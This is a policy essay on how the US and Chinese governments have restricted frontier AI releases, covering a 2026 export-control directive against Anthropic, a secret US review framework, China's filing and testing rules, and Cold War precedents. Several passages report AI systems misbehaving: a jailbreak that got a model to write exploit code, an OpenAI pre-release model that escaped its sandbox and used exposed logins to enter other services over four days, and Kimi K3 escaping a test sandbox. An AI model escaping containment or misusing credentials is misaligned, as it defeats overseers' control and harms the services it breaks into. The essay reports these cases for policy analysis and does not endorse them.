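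At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

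Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop new releases at every frontier developer.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find them, and that every model it tried, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also had outside support. More than 80 security executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's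 *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce removed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after his department evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's customers regained access the next day.

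By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Lutnick also recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

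The US government imposed this binding limit on Anthropic, a leading developer, over its public objections. The limit took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. China did nothing comparable in return. The case disproves the claim that a government racing for AI dominance will never restrain a national champion.

### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at officials' request, offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release and said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Sam Altman told his followers that it was bad news.

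The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Officials never ordered OpenAI to wait, so the delay was formally voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two products overnight, and Conner regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

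### The framework nobody can read

The review framework that Trump had ordered in June was ready in early August, and White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that even allied governments didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners.

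Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release instead of early ones.

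Exempting open models from the restrictions makes little sense as a safety policy, because a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall an open one that thousands of people have copied. It makes more sense as a race policy, since American open models compete with free Chinese ones. Commercial lobbying may also have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia, which favours open models, had staff at the meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

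Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that groups on the left and right want them published. In October, Conner was still asking who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The framework is hard to count as restraint because the process is secret. Nobody outside it can tell whether officials have used the framework to delay a model or ask for changes, or have approved everything they saw.

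### Is a prompt an export?

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Commerce had never used export controls to govern access to an AI model before June. It did so with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

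When an engineer in Toronto or a German student in California on a visa asks Fable a question, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, stay on a server. To restrict the engineer, Commerce has to treat the exchange as sending the model abroad. To restrict the student, it relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would clearly apply if Anthropic gave the student the weights.

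Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that its regulations don't cover. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although engineers can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. But the rule excludes object code despite the chance of reconstruction, so the chance of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a release.

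The regulation Lutnick cited also fits the order badly. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to the citizens of every ally.

Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case on a narrower theory. If an answer contains information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be an export. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

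The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. House members evidently thought existing law didn't clearly cover such use. Trump's Commerce Department had also given up a better tool in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Officials thought the rule stifled innovation.

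On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether other developers' models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had gone through the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Five days later the company Legion Legaltech sued. Commerce lifted the controls within a week, which removed most of the suit's urgency. A future developer more willing to litigate might not comply as Anthropic did, so the power that officials used in June may be weaker than it looked.

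### Security, retaliation or improvisation

David Sacks presented the directive as a reluctant last resort. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The administration had some reason to act quickly, since Mythos 5 is an exceptional hacking tool and Fable is the same model behind a filter. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

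That explains delays in general better than it explains this one. If much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic says CAISI's testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. No one has published a government assessment that contradicts this, and officials with serious evidence could have shared a summary.

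It was natural to suspect retaliation, because the controls came months after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth celebrated them and wrote that they vindicated his decision to throw the company out of the building. At first the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of similar ability. But OpenAI also had to hold back GPT-5.6, despite being on good terms with the administration, and Lee (2026) concluded from this in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic had not been singled out. Still, OpenAI got a request before launch, whereas Anthropic got a letter threatening prosecution. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused a request, that refusal could explain the difference without any grudge against the company.

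The restrictions look most like improvisation. Trump had promised in writing not to create a licensing system, and the review he had ordered didn't exist yet, so when officials became alarmed they used the most readily available legal tool. On the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A Semafor columnist later made a similar guess about the secret framework, that officials had no developed process to hide. Genuine alarm probably prompted the June directive, and ill will may have made it harsher.

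Whether the result amounts to licensing depends on what counts as a licence. Trump denied imposing one, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an executive order can't create a new licensing duty without a statute behind it. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* thought the Anthropic case might be a one-off. Still, a company now has good reason to think it could lose a powerful model by releasing it without the government's approval, which for a business planning a launch works much like a licence requirement.

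The present arrangement, though, lacks the protections of a licence. The government published the key length at which export controls on encryption applied, so companies could work out their duties while its methods stayed secret. De Mooy wants a published threshold for AI too, along with a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model, written reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. She counted roughly 100 organisations with approved early access and found no criteria for choosing them. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party the newest models before an election and refusing the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would not know if it had.

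The lack of rules matters for safety as well as fairness, because an impatient president can stop the reviews without asking Congress or telling anyone.

### Where the limits sit on the ladder

| Measure | Binding? | What it limited | Danger officials had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No | Nothing directly; it invited testing before release | Hacking |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Yes | Release, and use by the company's foreign staff | Foreign access to a hacking tool |
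| Request to OpenAI, 26 June | Not formally | Release | National security, apparently hacking again |
| Framework, August | No | Testing before release, closed models only | National security risks, undefined |

None of these measures limited training, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep building successors while their customers waited. The delays therefore shortened the American lead in released models by a few weeks but barely affected the lead in unreleased ones.

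The directive did affect internal use, though only by accident. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that foreign employees of Anthropic lost access to the company's own models for two weeks, until Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5. Rozenshtein observed that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Because the rule depended only on an employee's nationality, an American engineer could still have given Mythos 5 any task.

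The August framework may contain something similar. According to Axios, it limits employees' access during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed logs, but it is unclear from the report whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, this would be a real and useful rule on internal use. The order's emphasis on theft and confidentiality suggests that officials were thinking mainly about theft of the model.

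The published measures don't mention misalignment. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The order's benchmark covers only hacking. Hacking ability has some bearing on loss of control, because a model that hacks well would be harder to contain if it escaped, but a hacking test can't show whether a model would try to escape without being asked.

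In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July, a model broke out of its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies it as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose launch the government had restricted in June. Officials had been deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6, but a rule about customers can't contain a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

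The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the administration, proposes closing part of this gap by having developers disclose any system at or above the state of the art in hacking, whatever its stage of development. This would cover models that a company uses in-house and never sells. By contrast, officials asked in August for models close to release.

### Did the race produce the restrictions?

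A government that sees AI as a weapon has a motive to control who holds it. Several details of the June measures fit that motive. Lutnick relied on a rule about adversaries' military intelligence. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon, and the official who wanted Fable locked down was seeking time for America's own defences. In the executive order, Trump linked cybersecurity to "our global AI dominance". Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations.

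Three days after the order, Trump had also signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they relied on. A week later, his administration cut allies off from AI systems that they relied on. Some of those allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

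Yet a government with no rival might also have restricted such a model, because criminals and terrorists can use it too. Trump devoted a section of the order to prosecuting AI-assisted hackers. On other points, the race worked against restraint. It helped to stop the May draft and probably helped to keep open models out of the framework.

The directive also undermined a policy inspired by the race. In July 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including chips and models, so that other countries would adopt American technology and standards (White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025)). Foreign buyers now had to consider that Washington could abruptly cut off their access. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, told Axios that the directive showed the strategy behind the export programme no longer mattered to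 decision makers. He had earlier called the move baffling because the administration was loosening controls on chips for China at the time. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and security. Applications for the export programme closed on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the directive's controls.

RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written while Fable was still offline, warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and let Chinese developers win the competition for foreign sales. A company that loses access to Claude can install a Chinese open model, which is weaker but which no government can withdraw. The number of customers that did this is unknown, and the 18-day interruption gave large companies little time to move their software. The warning would be far stronger if such interruptions became routine.

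The administration accepted these drawbacks even though it was determined to win the AI race, which is evidence that seeing AI as a race doesn't rule out all restraint. But it imposed the restrictions over concerns about hacking and foreign access, and lifted them in under three weeks. A restriction meant to catch a misaligned model would have to last until the model had been checked, and apply to Americans working inside the company. The June measures give little reason to expect such a restriction.

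### Powers that Congress might grant

Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Amodei had asked for this power to apply when outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The *Center for American Progress* article proposes a similar, temporary power, with Congress requiring public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps allowing itself to override the president. Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but objects to a president doing so alone and in secret.

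The escape in July gave legislators a more urgent reason to act. On 23 July Ted Lieu, one of the Democrats who had questioned Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would amend the Homeland Security Act to put new duties on certain frontier developers (Yona, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). The bill is premised on loss of control, unlike anything the administration did in June. Lieu writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services.

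Those four days also illustrate the limit of a kill switch, which helps only after someone notices a problem and tells whoever can use the switch. LawAI, a legal research group, therefore calls for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate, and more information about what developers run internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. These measures would restrict developers much less than a cap on training.

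## How China limits its own AI developers

Chinese regulators have had a standing control over model releases since August 2023, whereas American officials improvised theirs in June 2026. A company must pass an official assessment, which usually takes months, before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rule covers the country's strongest developers. On the ladder of limits, it is a condition on release. It looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that racing governments won't restrain their leading developers, but how strong a counterexample it is depends on what officials test for and whether Beijing is racing towards the same goal as Washington.

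### Before a chatbot opens

China introduced its rules in stages. From 2022, companies had to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Rules on AI-made media followed in 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists their requirements as real-name checks on users, labelling and security assessments. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) then extended assessment and registration to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which include most chatbots open to the public.

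A company that has trained its own model and wants to put a chatbot in the app stores faces a test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, sets out the details.

1. The company samples each source of training data. If more than 5 per cent of a source is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source.
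2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.
3. It runs the tests. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
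4. It files the results. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a dual requirement: the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial one.
5. Once approved, it displays the model's name and filing number in the product. Since September 2025 it must also label generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

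A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* says registration usually takes two to five months after filing. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Regulators don't seem to refuse services often, though. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* cites CAC figures of 988 approved services and 598 registered applications by the end of June 2026. Regulators had approved 192 of those services since the end of February.

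A delay of two to five months is serious when the American lead is about eight months, but it affects only public release in mainland China. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to ChinaTalk, the filing system does not cover companies' internal systems, military research or overseas business. A developer can therefore train a successor, or use a new model to write its code, while officials are still checking the old one.

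The government deliberately narrowed its rules on generative AI. The April 2023 draft covered research and development as well as services, required generated content to be true and accurate, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). By July the government had exempted research, required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy, removed the fines, and added articles encouraging innovation in algorithms and chips. Chinese companies were rushing to compete with ChatGPT at the time, so the change fits the view that rivalry loosens rules. But companies and scholars had also complained that no language model could meet the accuracy requirement.

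China's approval system hurts its developers less than the same rules would hurt American ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. While Baidu waited for approval, its customers could not easily switch to ChatGPT.

### When a company breaks the rules

Providers must stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct it and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require providers to explain a model's training data and algorithm. For breaches that no other law covers, officials start with a warning or an order to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Other laws carry heavier penalties, such as fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover under the data protection law.

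App stores help enforce the rules. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and Britain, reports that some stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now require a registration number before listing new ones. Losing access to customers probably worries a chatbot company more than a small fine. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) says a campaign in spring 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including tools for making fake nude images. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes enforcement as significantly more intense by the end of that year.

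Beijing doesn't appear to have publicly fined a leading developer under the 2023 rules. The large companies may be complying, or officials may be settling matters with them in private. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the national standard, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts amid "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". The standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies treat it as the benchmark for getting a model registered, so they have more reason to meet it when the model is tested than afterwards.

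### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks in the standard are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services. Companies must write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others.

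None of the standard's 31 listed risks is about helping someone make a biological weapon, or about a model that resists correction. An official could stretch "endangering national security" to cover the weapon, but the test's 90 per cent pass mark is ill-suited to that purpose, because a model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 sampled and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, and keyword filters can catch much of what remains, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster. The closest the standard comes to addressing hidden goals is a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are concealed triggers that make a model misbehave.

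Political control explains much of this design. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, notes that the drafters' idea of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Other rules go beyond censorship. In April 2026 five agencies issued rules on AI that imitates human relationships, and these took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* lists among their provisions a mode for minors with time limits and regular reality reminders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft of these rules as a significant move beyond content control towards addressing wider social harms.

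Chinese officials take catastrophic AI risk seriously, at least in their policy documents. In a September 2024 framework, regulators said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework's 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

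Hardly any of this binds a developer:

| Measure | Can officials punish a breach? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes | Political content, discrimination, personal rights |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Yes | Fakes and deception |
| Rules on human-like AI, 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, harm to minors |
| National standard, 2025 | Indirectly, by refusing to register the service | The 31 content risks |
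| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Apparently not | Security failures, including "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | No | Testing, vulnerabilities, abuse of frontier AI |

The agent guidelines are the hardest case to judge. According to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents under the guidelines, and users should keep the final decision. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of legal systems published five months later, concludes that China's regime doesn't cover agents at all. Both can be right if the guidelines are advice with no penalty for ignoring it. The Cybersecurity Law has also had a clause on AI since January 2026, but it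 commits the government to better risk monitoring and gives developers no specific duty.

China's voluntary measures go furthest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them, including for alignment. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A model that crossed one could face limits on further development. Zhang and colleagues want the government to make such policies mandatory, since the current rules mainly address content and security. They also report that DeepSeek has apparently tested its models for self-replication but has not published the results.

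In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. China's national standard does not require anyone to check whether a model can do this.

### The crackdown on platform companies

Beijing clearly has power over its leading technology companies, and it used that power before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they stopped a share sale of about $37 billion by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove Didi, the leading ride-hailing company, days after it had listed in New York. The CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan a year later. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in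 core school subjects and limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

China's crackdown lasted about two years, compared with 18 days for the controls on Anthropic. No American administration has done anything similar to Google or Meta.

The campaign ended when the economy weakened. In March 2022, as share prices collapsed and covid lockdowns spread, Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish it soon. China's economy grew by 3 per cent that year, far below the target of about 5.5 per cent. In December the leadership said that platform companies should show what they could do for growth, jobs and international competition. Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including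 Ma and DeepSeek's founder.

Officials seem to have reversed course more to support economic growth than to compete with foreign rivals, although the reference to international competition suggests they had both in mind. They may also have thought the campaign had achieved its aim, because no technology boss has challenged the regulators as Ma did.

The crackdown is poor evidence that Beijing would slow AI. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argued in 2022 that the government used it to push big technology companies towards core technologies, including AI. If she is right, officials were punishing shopping and ride-hailing companies partly to direct more engineers and money to the contest with America.

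### The AI law that never came

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan. That summer, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required companies to get a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. Requiring a permit for development would have been stricter than anything in force in China, America or Europe. The State Council listed the draft law again in 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, and no such law has passed.

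Officials have not said publicly that they dropped the law because of the race. Narrow rules are quicker to write and easier to change, and Chinese regulators have preferred them since before ChatGPT. Still, a government that worried more about the dangers than about the burden on its companies had three years to act. Chambers, a legal directory, describes officials as continuing to explore unified legislation, and Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into a broader law.

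### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

If China's leaders don't think they are in a race to AGI, we can't learn much from their rules about how a government in such a race behaves. Several specialists think they aren't racing to AGI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is to improve the rest of the economy with AI, not to reach AGI. He pointed to "AI Plus", a national programme to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Transformer notes that the programme's plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

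China doesn't appear to be racing to build AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which Transformer says a serious state AGI project would need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI thinks spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong factories and plenty of data. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US–China race for dominance largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

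The specialists agree more on the facts than on the reasons for them. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A government that lacks the resources for one race has good reason to say it is running a different one, and its aims might change once it has the chips. China is certainly racing to make chips. Chan compares its push for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". He says Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year.

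The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. China's armed forces and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence. In 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, a precaution states take with people who know strategic secrets.

China could also have a secret project, which the filing system wouldn't reveal because military research is exempt. But a frontier training run needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and China is short of the chips. A secret run would mean taking chips from companies that already complain of having too few. The lack of evidence for a secret project is therefore some reason to doubt that one exists, though it would be a weaker reason if the chip shortage eased.

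Beijing seems to be competing hard over AI as an industry and a source of national power, without having bet on AGI as the end goal. It is still in a race in the broad sense, and it has kept its release rules throughout, including during the excitement over DeepSeek. So a competing government will accept months of delay for something it cares about. The Party has delayed products mainly to maintain political control. Beijing's import permits for Nvidia's H200 chips can similarly slow Chinese developers, and are probably meant to keep them buying Chinese chips.

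Beijing's aims could still change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may itself push China into one.

### What Chinese officials said in autumn 2026

Xi Jinping set China's official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, saying that AI must always be under human control. In the same passage he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Chinese officials use that phrase about American export controls, so he was combining a safety argument with a trade complaint.

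In September, American developers called for a slowdown in AI development. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security at home, meaning defence against American models. The state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Anthropic's appeal as a Cold War tactic. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the UN, urged governments that month to be careful with military AI to avoid an arms race.

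At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to China's official account of the talks, he proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). A promise to prevent misuse would not slow the training of AI models. On 26 September, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

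Xi gave up little by sounding open to limits, because China is behind and a slowdown at the frontier would mostly hold back American companies. He offered no limit on Chinese companies. In November China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Chen Xu, who chaired the preparatory talks, said members had reached an important consensus on AI and were focused on its safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)). The next day Xi told business leaders there that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground" and that the region should turn its strengths in innovation into growth (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*).

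## When rivals have limited their own programmes

Trump and Xi both say that people must keep control of AI, but neither has agreed to slow down any company. The Cold War superpowers sometimes limited their own programmes, even though they trusted each other less than the United States and China do now. The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Congress also withdrew the United States from a three-way contest to build a supersonic airliner.

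### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced, without asking for anything in return, that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The programme had been running since 1943.

Much of the pressure came from inside the administration. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, doubted that the weapons were useful and asked for a review, and the president's science advisers recommended giving them up, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme. Outside the administration, Congressman Richard McCarthy had been attacking the secrecy around the weapons, and thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial in 1968. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also points to the Vietnam War, where America's use of herbicides was drawing intense criticism.

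American officials played down the military value of germ weapons when Nixon gave them up. According to Issues in Science and Technology, secret American field trials had already shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The article suggests that planners feared hostile poor countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and that Nixon's announcement was partly meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort. If so, he was protecting an American advantage. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

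Nixon's first announcement left out toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and he added them in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits this to the biologist Matthew Meselson alone. That is probably too generous, since members of Congress had also complained about the omission. Still, the episode shows how much a well-placed scientist could influence a decision that the armed forces didn't care much about.

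In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons. It had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a much larger weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

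Soviet scientists who later left the programme said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's renunciation was sincere, but nobody could check it, and it didn't reassure the Soviets. The United States could risk Soviet cheating because it relied on nuclear weapons for its safety, but a government that expects AI to be the decisive weapon could not take a similar risk.

### Nuclear tests above ground

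The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons once before, in 1958, by informal understanding. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within two months set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did. Soviet engineers had evidently been preparing during the pause, and no agreement required any of the three governments to disclose such preparations.

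The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 was narrower and lasted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Much of this was because some tests were easier to detect than others. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up radioactive dust from a test in the air thousands of miles away, while an underground test could look like a small earthquake. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites to tell the two apart. It lowered its demand to seven visits a year, Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most, and the two sides banned only the tests they could detect without visits.

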